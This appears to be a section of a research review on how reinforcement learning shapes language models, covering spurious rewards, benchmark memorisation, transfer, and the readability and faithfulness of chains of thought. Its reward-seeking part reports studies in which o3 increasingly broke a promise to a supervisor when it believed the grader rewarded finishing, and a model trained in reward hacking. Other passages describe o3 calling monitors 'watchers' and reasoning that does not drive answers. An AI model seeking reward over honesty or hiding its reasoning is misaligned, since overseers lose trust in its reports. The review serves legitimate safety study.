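Before RL, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it. Asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program and then wrote the program's output itself, correct to more than a dozen decimal places. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% of the time for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%.

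If each style had kept its success rate, as in the earlier two-style example, this shift would have raised accuracy from 49.4% to about 59%, which is roughly half the gain. The rest must come from changes in other habits. Shao and colleagues mention that the model also repeated itself less.

To test the role of code, the researchers made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they gave the format reward only to solutions without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. Rewarding wrong answers still improved accuracy on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code does not fully explain the gains.

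The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also wrote code often, but its solutions were less accurate with code (39.9%) than without (61.5%). Training with the wrong-answer reward made code rarer in this model and more common in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so each model moved towards the style that already worked better for it.

When trained with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first used code in more of its solutions. That share then fell to 47% by step 150, as the model's solutions in ordinary language became more accurate. This reversal did not happen with random rewards.

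### Why random rewards can change a model

With random rewards, GRPO is as likely to lower the probability of a correct solution as to raise it, and the advantages in each group still add up to zero, so something other than the reward must make the model change in a consistent direction.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping explains the steady gains. If clipping drops a token from the update once its probability has risen by a fifth, a token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points, but one at 1% can gain only 0.2. Over many updates, this could favour what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, their runs did not show the steady gains, although some improved or worsened by chance.

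*Exploration vs Exploitation* reports nearly the opposite for the same model. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, and clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Clipping made the model's outputs less varied, but lower variety did not reliably raise accuracy.

That paper instead offers a model of how much useful signal random rewards destroy. If c of 16 solutions are correct, the expected loss is c(16 − c)/16, which is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This fits the observation that accurate models train more smoothly. But the loss is also 1.75 when 2 solutions are correct, and in every case it equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided. The formula can explain why noise harms some models less, but not why those models improve.

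Qwen2.5-Math-7B appears to have memorised many problems from the MATH-500 test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model completed no problem exactly and answered 2% correctly.

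Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated long arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on these expressions, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly made the model worse at mathematics. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from recalling memorised problems.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for this recall inside the model. During training with wrong-answer rewards, the Qwen model became more certain of MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and solutions. Copying activity from layers 18–20 of the trained model into the base model recovered much of the accuracy, and scaling certain neurons in the identified layers strengthened or weakened the effect. But they classed a question as leaked if the model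 got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what they set out to show, because a better answering style could also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

**Gains without memorised questions.** Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards can help on newly generated problems too. They applied RL to copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training and tested them on synthetic school-level arithmetic:

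| Point in training | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Near the end of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| After 5 billion tokens of mid-training | large | 26.8 points |

The last gain came mainly from four of eight runs, which reached 59.0–77.5%. Across twelve mid-training copies, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. This instability may explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit for the finished OLMo 2 model.

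To test whether the mid-training copy had gained more only because it sampled better solutions, Mao and colleagues trained the last two copies in the table on identical solutions with identical random rewards. The mid-training copy still gained more. It gained 4.5 points with one set of solutions and 13.7 with the other, while the other copy gained 0.6 and 2.9. The difference therefore came from the models' parameters as well as their samples.

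In another experiment, researchers replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A model cannot learn arithmetic from meaningless questions, so the training probably made it more consistent in using a way of answering it already had. The best-run figures overstate what random rewards can do on their own, because picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers.

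Developers sometimes use random rewards to test whether benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later open model, describes a run with random rewards that did not improve scores on any benchmark, and treats this as a sign that the data was clean. This is weak evidence, since a model may also fail to improve because it has no useful habit for random rewards to amplify.

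These experiments show that some earlier evidence for sharpening is less general than it looks. Many of the studies tested Qwen models on MATH-500, and with that combination almost any disturbance to the model can improve the score. A large gain there is therefore weak evidence of how much correct rewards can teach a different model.

### Tasks with many steps

In agentic tasks, a model acts over several turns and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Pretraining data contain fewer examples of this than of mathematics, so RL may add more new abilities here than it does in mathematics. A model is also less likely to succeed by accident when a program checks its actions as well as the outcome.

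Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 base models with their finished versions on three sets of such tasks. They gave the base models a simple prompt and a lenient program for reading their commands. The finished versions usually did better with one attempt, but the base models often overtook them within 128 attempts. On WebShop, where the model has to find a product matching a description, the results for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 were:

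| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded every time | 0% of tasks | 26.0% |
| Succeeded sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

This base model overtook its finished version after about three attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter base model had not done so after 128.

The paper summarises such curves with a measure of how much a model gains from retries:

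S(K) = average over k below K of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

The "sharpening tax" is the base model's S(K) minus the finished model's. It was positive in 36 of 42 comparisons at K = 128, but it can be positive even when the finished model solves more tasks than the base model. Suppose the finished model solves 90% of tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, while its base model solves 10% with one attempt and 80% with 128. Retries add 70 percentage points for the base model and nothing for the finished one, so the tax is positive. As Oh and colleagues acknowledge, the measure combines two effects, solving fewer tasks and needing fewer attempts.

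The comparison is also weak evidence about RL by itself, because the finished models had gone through several kinds of training, and developers have not fully disclosed their methods. The researchers turned off the long reasoning mode in every model that had one, which may have removed part of what the models had learned from RL.

Their own training runs give more direct evidence. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a grid without falling into holes. The averages over five runs were:

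| Game | Training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | None | 20.7% | 76.6% |
| Sokoban | PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% |
| Sokoban | PPO, adaptive temperature | 61.1% | 69.7% |
| FrozenLake | None | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| FrozenLake | PPO | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| FrozenLake | PPO, adaptive temperature | 65.0% | 80.0% |

The adaptive method samples at a higher temperature on tasks the model usually fails and at a lower one on tasks it usually solves. It recovered part of the lost coverage and raised pass@1, so the loss comes partly from how developers sample during training. Ordinary RL showed the same pattern here as in mathematics, which supports the idea that RL narrows the range of a model's outputs on many kinds of task. However, random moves can sometimes solve small grid puzzles, which inflates the starting model's pass@128.

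### Transfer to other subjects

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, asked whether RL on one subject makes a model better at others. They used 16 tests to compare 14 publicly released RL-trained models with the same models before RL. On average, accuracy rose by 3.6 points in the subjects used for RL and fell by 1.5 points in other subjects.

Results varied widely between models. One 7-billion-parameter model trained on code gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on other subjects. Another, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on mathematics and code, gained 30 points on those subjects and 46 on the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model specialised in mathematics, so much of the 46-point gain may have come from learning to answer general questions in the expected form.

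To remove such differences, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate R1. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on general reasoning, using 40,000 problems for each and the same algorithm and settings. None improved significantly outside its own area, and the mathematics and code copies became significantly worse outside theirs. When the researchers looked at separate subjects, gains carried over between mathematics and code, but not from either to law, finance or medicine. They attribute this to the more structured reasoning that mathematics and code share.

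Questions in law and medicine often depend on facts that a model doesn't learn by practicing algebra. A larger model that already knew those facts might benefit more from checking its work carefully, so the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model may not apply to the largest models. The results still show that a model can use a reasoning style in every subject without becoming more accurate in all of them.

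RL can improve a model's answers in a science when the training problems come from that science. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan et al., 2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model trained on 640,730 problems from 375 chemistry tasks, such as predicting a molecule's scent or designing one with given properties. It outperformed general-purpose models and human experts at molecular design. Because ether0 had learned to imitate long reasoning texts before RL, its results don't show that RL on chemistry problems would lead a base model to write long reasoning by itself.

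### When short answers win

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Think or Not Think*, trained models that take images as input, rewarding correct answers. On visual perception tasks, models trained to answer immediately matched or beat models trained to reason first. Identifying an object requires few steps that depend on one another, so the theory of transformers gives less reason to expect extra text to help.

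If short answers succeed as often as long ones, the exponential formula leaves the balance between them unchanged, and any penalty on length favours short answers. Whether a model learns to write long answers therefore depends on the task, which affects how well each style works, and on the reward, which defines success. The starting model matters just as much, because RL can strengthen only what appears in the model's samples. *Olmo 3* reports that whether the same RL produced longer and more complex reasoning depended on the data used in mid-training.

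The starting model seems to influence the wording more than the task or the reward does. Before reinforcement learning, "Okay" was already a cue for reasoning in Olmo, and Python was a common format in Qwen2.5-Math. The task and the reward then influence how often each available style appears.

### Reinforcement learning from human preferences

RLHF is an older method with the same form of objective, but its reward is based on people's judgements. It also made answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models tended to favour longer answers, and that training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. As with random rewards, a signal that ignored quality was enough for most of the measured gain. But answers grew longer in RLHF because the reward models favoured length, whereas extra steps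 in mathematics can help to produce the answer.

R1's final round of RL combined rewards for helpfulness with rewards for correct answers. It improved the model's open-ended answers far more than its mathematics.

Both kinds of training make a model's outputs less varied. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF reduced variety much more than supervised fine-tuning did, although it performed better on unfamiliar inputs. In mathematics, less variety can mean that more of the model's answers are right. But a request for a poem has many good answers, so losing variety is more likely to remove useful ones.

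The changes to individual tokens are also similar. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with chat versions, including one trained with RLHF. At most positions, both versions ranked the same token first. The differences were mainly stylistic, such as linking phrases and safety warnings. Meng and colleagues found similarly sparse differences after RLVR, but in their experiments the changed tokens could add or remove the whole gain in mathematical accuracy.

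**Small changes to the parameters.** Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that RL changed only 5–30% of parameters across ten models and seven algorithms, some used for preferences and some for verifiable rewards. Rounding may partly explain this. Models often store each parameter with only two or three significant digits, so a very small update can leave the stored value unchanged.

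A sparse change differs from the rank-1 change that Cai and colleagues studied, because a change to a scattered tenth of the numbers in a matrix usually takes many rank-1 components to describe exactly. Both findings can be true if one component produces most of the gain in accuracy and the others have little effect on test scores.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose a general reason for these small changes, which is that RL favours the solutions to a new task that are closest to the starting model in KL divergence. They compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on language and robotics tasks. At similar success on the new task, the models trained with RL kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, measured on the new task.

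An example with invented numbers shows why. A base model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 1% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 69%. A trained model that always used A would have a KL divergence from the base model of ln(1/0.30), or 1.20. One that always used B would have a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or 4.61. The closest model that is always correct uses both methods in their original proportions of 30 to 1, and its divergence is ln(1/0.31), or 1.17. Its distribution is the base model's distribution given that the answer is correct, which the exponential formula approaches as β goes to zero.

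During RL, the model samples method A thirty times as often as method B, so it tends to stay near the solution that uses A even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples that use B would move it much further away. Shenfeld and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they could calculate the closest correct solution. A model trained to imitate that solution forgot even less than one trained with RL, so forgetting seems to depend more on how far the model moves than on the training algorithm.

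The argument applies to any reward that several kinds of output can satisfy, and it is the best support for the view that RL has a characteristic effect on language models. But it describes only a tendency, and training can still change a model a great deal. If only a very rare method works, even the nearest solution is far from the base model. ProRL's repeated resets show that many small changes can also add up to a large one.

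### Selecting a character

Some researchers describe the same tendency in terms of characters. Pretraining teaches a model to predict many kinds of writer, and later training may mainly determine which of them it imitates. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, an online essay, gives the example of a model trained on text by three people: Larry, who is rude; Bob, who is careful; and Alice, who is clever and honest. Supervised fine-tuning on polite answers makes the model less likely to write like Larry, though it still can. RL may similarly make the model more likely to write like Alice if answers in her style earn the most reward. A commenter links the idea to the researcher Sam Marks's Persona Selection Model.

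The character view fits several findings about reasoning. Tang and colleagues suspected that phrases such as "brain fart" came from internet forums, and an opening word was enough to make Olmo write like the reasoning examples in its mid-training data. The view also predicts that rewarding one behaviour will make others more common. If careful mathematicians in the training data also tend to admit mistakes, rewarding correct answers could make a model admit mistakes more often, even when doing so does not affect its score.

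The essay then argues that this picture fails under strong RL. A model that was only choosing among human characters should keep reasoning in a broadly human way, but with strong enough RL its chain of thought can become hard to read. The essay says that RL at that point favours whatever earns reward, whether or not a person would write that way.

Language drift is good evidence against the idea that every output imitates a particular kind of person, but weaker evidence against selection in general. The formula for the optimal distribution applies to all texts, including fragments and private shorthand, and a small β can make a very rare one dominant. Selection can therefore produce text very unlike any familiar character's. The essay leaves open where mild RL becomes strong RL and how to measure the change.

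### Seeking the reward itself

A model could do well at mathematics, programming and almost any other task with a reward by working out how the grader will score its answer, then writing an answer that will score well. Researchers call this strategy reward-seeking.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A simple game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking the reward without any concept of reward. A language model that refrains from cheating on a programming test because it expects the grader to notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

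A model that seeks reward and a model that wants to do what its developers intended behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished between them by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

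The researchers applied this to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that contained no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. To check whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, Højmark and colleagues also set users' preferences against developers', with no grader involved. Across 14 programming tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose during RL on average, while the results without a grader changed comparatively little.

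A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. Practice in exploiting particular tests had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general.

The o3 results come from one training run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. This was a short course project, but it is evidence against the idea that any amount of RLVR makes a model seek reward. OpenAI's run may have been longer or more varied.

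### Why general habits spread

*Physics of RL* describes a toy mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, training on enough different tasks can make the habit dominant even if it is extremely rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers argue that developers need to identify these pressures before they can address the causes of misaligned traits.

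A simple calculation shows how variety can favour a general habit. Suppose each relevant update multiplies the odds of a helpful habit by 1.01, and there are 1,000 updates. A general habit starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 and helps on every task. A narrow trick starts at 1 to 100 but helps on only one task. If all the updates come from that task, both odds grow about 21,000-fold, and the trick stays 100 times ahead. If the updates are spread evenly over 20 tasks, the trick gets only 50 of them and ends up in less than 2% of answers on its task. The general habit still benefits from all 1,000 and appears in about two thirds of answers. (The calculation ignores competition between the two.)

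A model's traits before RL still affect what RL amplifies. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines this effect, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics that favour traits with an early lead. A developer could therefore influence the outcome through pretraining and fine-tuning as well as through the rewards.

Checking one's work can spread for the same reason as reward-seeking. It helps with algebra, geometry and programming, so updates from all three strengthen it, while a trick for one type of equation is strengthened only by problems of that type. On this view, ordinary RL produces reasoning-style output, but only under conditions that many other tasks lack. The starting model must sometimes check its work, and checking must raise the reward often enough to justify the extra text.

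## Whether the written reasoning stays readable and does the work

Some models trained with RL switch languages in the middle of an argument, and others write passages that people can't follow. If RL only made a base model's existing solutions more common, the chains of thought should still read like the ordinary text the base model learned from. Even a clear chain may not accurately show how the model found its answer, because the model may have settled on the answer before writing the chain.

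### Mixed languages

DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese to its base model, which had learned from text in many languages. When training R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, not on R1-Zero. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language, scored about the same in mathematics and did slightly worse in programming. Sullivan and Koller and others cite the reward as evidence that readable reasoning reduces accuracy, but the test found only a slight loss, and only in programming.

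Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted switches between English and Chinese in answers to Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems:

| Model | Latest kind of training | Answers with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text prediction | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% |
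| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and RLHF | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR | 27.1% |

On the English versions, these models almost never switched.

Li and colleagues conclude that the RLVR stage introduces language mixing. The table supports this better for QwQ than for DeepSeek's models, since R1-Zero switched languages less often than R1, even though R1 had a reward against switching. This result may conflict with DeepSeek's account because Li and colleagues always took the most probable token. Their better evidence comes from checkpoints of a small model, which mixed languages more as RL progressed. Its mixed-language answers also scored higher than its single-language answers to the same questions, so GRPO would have reinforced the mixing.

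Preventing QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words lowered its accuracy on the Chinese MATH-500 problems by 5.6 percentage points. But on fill-in questions from China's college entrance examination, the model did better when it wrote only Chinese. Switching between Chinese and English seems to help on some problems and hurt on others. When a small classifier predicted which switches would help and guided the model accordingly, accuracy rose by 2.92 points.

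Many of the switches introduced an English technical term or a stock phrase such as "wait a minute" or "Final Answer". Blocking English also removed these cues, and a single opening word could change Olmo's accuracy greatly. The drop in accuracy on MATH-500 therefore doesn't show that English expresses the mathematics better. Bilingual people also switch languages, and Sullivan and Koller doubt that the habit counts as language drift. Qwen2.5-32B already switched languages in 15% of its answers before any RL, which is compatible with sharpening.

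### Illegible passages

Some passages are much stranger than a switch between languages. Sullivan and Koller quote GPT-5 reasoning that the evaluator METR uncovered, including the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." According to a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay about chains of thought, OpenAI's o3 wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

Another commenter, who studied o3's training, reports that such repetition appeared almost entirely after safety training, while the earlier RL for capabilities had changed what some words meant. For example, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that before any safety training, o3 increasingly used "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it. A shift like this is harder to notice than gibberish because the sentences still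 look like English.

Newer models also write unusual text. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes an Apollo Research finding that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context but were more common when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop.

The commenters disagree about whether RL produces drift by default or flaws particular to o3's training caused it. Most other companies' models write chains that are easier to read. But those companies may have trained their models to write readable chains, and they disclose little about this, so comparing their models with o3 cannot settle the dispute.

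Removing the illegible parts of a chain of thought made models considerably less accurate, according to Sullivan and Koller's summary of Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). This is the most direct evidence that illegible text helps models reach correct answers.

Another result in the same paper has proved unreliable. Jose had GPT-4o rate the legibility of R1's reasoning on 100 graduate-level science questions, with three attempts at each. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the test with the same code but a different company running the model. A higher rating means less legible text:

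| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's test) | 4.3 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

GPT-4o had rated about a fifth of the original chains 7 or higher, but it rated none of the new ones above 5. On the questions where R1's original reasoning had been hardest to read, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48%. A faulty installation of the model probably produced much of the gibberish. Jose found the criticism convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but still considers the results on how models use illegible text interesting.

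Nostalgebraist did not repeat the removal experiment. Cutting passages out of a chain also shortens it and separates steps that belonged together, which could lower accuracy even if the passages contained nothing useful. Replacing them with the same amount of readable text would be a better test. Length mattered in an informal test with QwQ, where less legible chains led to more correct answers, but the advantage disappeared once the researcher accounted for length.

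### What outcome rewards permit

Sullivan and Koller asked whether RLVR alone can cause language to drift. Their measure of drift, written out for questions x, is:

drift = average over x of KL(human language given x ‖ model given x)

Here "human language" means the distribution of chains and answers that people would write. The first theorem states that drift has no upper limit when the reward depends only on correct answers. The proof uses a model that responds to each question with the chain people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. This model gets the highest possible reward. The proof then mixes it with the starting model and gradually reduces the starting model's share. The reward never falls, but the probability of nearly all ordinary text approaches zero, so the drift grows without limit. When the starting model's share is one in a million, the drift has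 increased by about ln(1,000,000), or 13.8.

By the second theorem, drift under SFT has a finite limit. Because the model's error in predicting the example texts must not increase during SFT, the model has to keep giving those texts a reasonable probability, and they lie at a fixed distance from human language. The limit depends on the examples and may be large. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular SFT run could drift more than a particular RLVR run.

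These theorems describe what the two objectives allow, not what training usually produces. GRPO can reinforce a bizarre chain of thought only if the model samples it.

A KL penalty also restores a limit on drift. The optimal distribution is P* = P₀ × exp(r/β)/Z, and Z is at most e^(1/β) when rewards are between 0 and 1. Every text therefore keeps at least e^(−1/β) times its base probability, so the optimal model's drift exceeds the base model's by at most 1/β. This limit is 10 at β = 0.1. At DeepSeek's value of 0.001 it is 1,000, which is hardly a restriction, and DeepSeek also replaced the reference model every 400 steps.

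### Whether high reward requires unreadable text

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem is more worrying. It states that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher reward. They conclude that developers cannot keep chains of thought readable without giving up some performance.

The proof depends on wrong answers, which people sometimes give and a model with the highest possible reward never gives. KL divergence is infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to something that has a positive probability under the other, so such a model has infinite drift whatever its chains of thought look like.

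Suppose that people solve a problem correctly 60% of the time. A model learns to write exactly the solutions that people write, in the same words, but writes the correct ones more often:

| Model's accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 99% | 1.18 |
| 99.99% | 3.01 |
| 100% | Infinite |

This definition of drift is a poor measure of readability. Every chain in this example is one that a person would write. The drift comes only from leaving out human mistakes, and a small amount of drift is enough for 99% accuracy. Measured in the opposite direction, from the model to human language, the perfect model's divergence is only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. But a model that writes like a person half the time and writes gibberish the other half has a drift of only about ln 2, or 0.69.

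Sullivan and Koller concede that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, with no change in the chains, but they argue that this would still be language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, the model would be writing incorrect reasoning followed by correct answers, so its words must have changed their meaning. This argument works only for problems that have no readable solution, because on other problems the model could instead write the correct solutions that a few people do find.

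The theorem is correct, but it does not prove that high reward requires an unreadable chain. Experiments are needed to determine whether readability reduces accuracy in practice, and Sullivan and Koller's own experiment did not test this.

### Three small models on GSM8K

They did test the idea that drift accompanies new behaviour. RL's Razor suggests that a model will stay close to its starting point if it can earn the reward by sharpening what it already does. A task that requires new behaviour forces the model further away, and the reward does nothing to keep its language ordinary.

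They trained three small base models on GSM8K word problems, five times with RLVR and five times by imitating written solutions. The base models often answered the question and then went on to invent further questions and answer those too. Since the reward counted only the last answer, the researchers recorded separately how often the first answer was right:

| Model | Base, first of several answers | Base, last answer | After RLVR | After SFT |
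|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

Qwen could have gone from 20% to about 61% just by learning to stop, which accounts for roughly two thirds of its gain from RLVR. Learning to stop would have brought Llama to only about 8% and Gemma to 3%, so they had to learn something else.

Sullivan and Koller measured how well other models could follow the reasoning, as a proxy for drift. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito argue in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) that this is a useful way to assess reasoning models. Sullivan and Koller cut each chain at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and at each point had three small instruction-trained models guess the writing model's final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched that answer, even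 if the answer was wrong.

They also repeated the test with readers that had gone through the same training as the writer in separate runs. The table compares RLVR and SFT versions of similar accuracy. A negative number means that the RLVR chains were harder to follow:

| Model | Instruction-trained readers | Readers trained like the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | −0.18 | −0.14 |
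| Qwen | +0.01 | +0.39 |

As predicted, Llama and Gemma became less legible than their SFT counterparts, and Qwen did not. The second column suggests that separate RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma produced different habits, so a model trained on the same data may not reliably understand another's reasoning.

The drift in these models is mild. On a question about a $100 visit to a dog groomer, Llama mislabeled the price "the total cost of the dog" but still subtracted the discount correctly. In another solution it wrote "2 - 25 = 23". Gemma had to add Lily's 50 friends to Amy's 70. It wrongly gave Lily 50 + 50 = 100 friends, then added 20 to reach the correct total of 120. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that such careless wording is still far from "Ear illusions".

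A more serious weakness is that the comparison is between RLVR chains and SFT chains, not between RLVR chains and the base model's own. SFT taught the models to imitate clear written solutions, so it may have made their reasoning easier to follow while RLVR left readability unchanged. The test also measures how early a reader can predict the answer, so even a clear chain scores badly if the decisive step comes last.

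The evidence for a link to new behaviour comes from three models that differ in many other ways. It is also unclear whether training let Llama and Gemma solve problems they couldn't solve before, because a base model that solves 8% of questions in one attempt might solve many more in a hundred.

### Is the model compressing its thoughts?

A popular explanation for strange chains of thought is compression. Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so some developers reward shorter chains, and a model could respond by fitting more information into each token. The clipped sentences and missing words in many chains seem consistent with this explanation.

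An informal comparison from December 2025 measured the entropy of token frequencies in text from Qwen3 models to test whether their reasoning packs more information into each token. If it did, the models should use a wider range of tokens more evenly, which would raise the entropy. Instead, the RL-trained Qwen3-4B's reasoning had about 0.7 bits less entropy than an instruction-trained version's, equivalent to choosing among 38% fewer equally common tokens. Qwen3-8B's reasoning also had lower entropy than ordinary answers and the base model's text.

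This is only weak evidence against compression. Token frequencies ignore word order, and answers meant for users contain varied wording that adds entropy but little useful information. RL might remove this variety first and compress the reasoning later, in which case entropy would fall and then rise. Testing that would require several checkpoints from one long run, which the comparison did not include.

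*The unintelligibility is ours* examines the shorthand itself. DeepSeek V3.2, which was trained with a length penalty, wrote more tersely as its chains went on. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". But each full word is a single token, and each abbreviation takes two. A later passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand and 89 with the words written out.

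These chains occasionally included Chinese, and in a phrase meaning "also don't know", the model wrote a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this error when they type Chinese phonetically. Since the model doesn't type, it probably learned the error from hastily written human text, and the abbreviations may have come from the same kind of source. The essay concludes that the model was imitating human notes rather than inventing a more efficient language. Training selected a style already in the base model's distribution, which resembles the internet phrases that Tang and colleagues found in Ring-Zero.

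Compression also explains little about the other cases. R1-Zero mixed languages without any reward for brevity, and in Sullivan and Koller's printed examples, the RL-trained Llama usually wrote more words than the version trained by imitation. Repeating "disclaim" doesn't shorten the text either. Length penalties may still encourage terse notes. Sullivan and Koller cite *Large language models do not always need readable language* (2026), in which prompting alone produced compressed text that people couldn't read but models could still use.

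### Whether the answer depends on the chain

A chain of thought can be readable and still have no influence on the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the researcher Pavel Izmailov doubts that RL gives models any incentive to write reasoning that reflects how they reached the answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this in two ways:

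- **Causal importance.** The researchers cut the chain after each token and calculate how probable the model's final answer is at that point. They compare each value with the probability after the full chain, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and average the results. If the answer is as probable before the chain as after it, the score is zero.
- **Sufficiency.** They delete the final answer from the chain and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if both readings lead to the same answer and 0 otherwise.

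One study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks, one at a time. The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had practically chosen its answer before it began to reason. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

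The researchers then trained models to answer the same tasks immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the models that reasoned. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned led by 18 points. This fits the theory of transformers, which holds that a single pass can handle many small puzzles. RL can therefore improve the answers without making them depend on the written reasoning.

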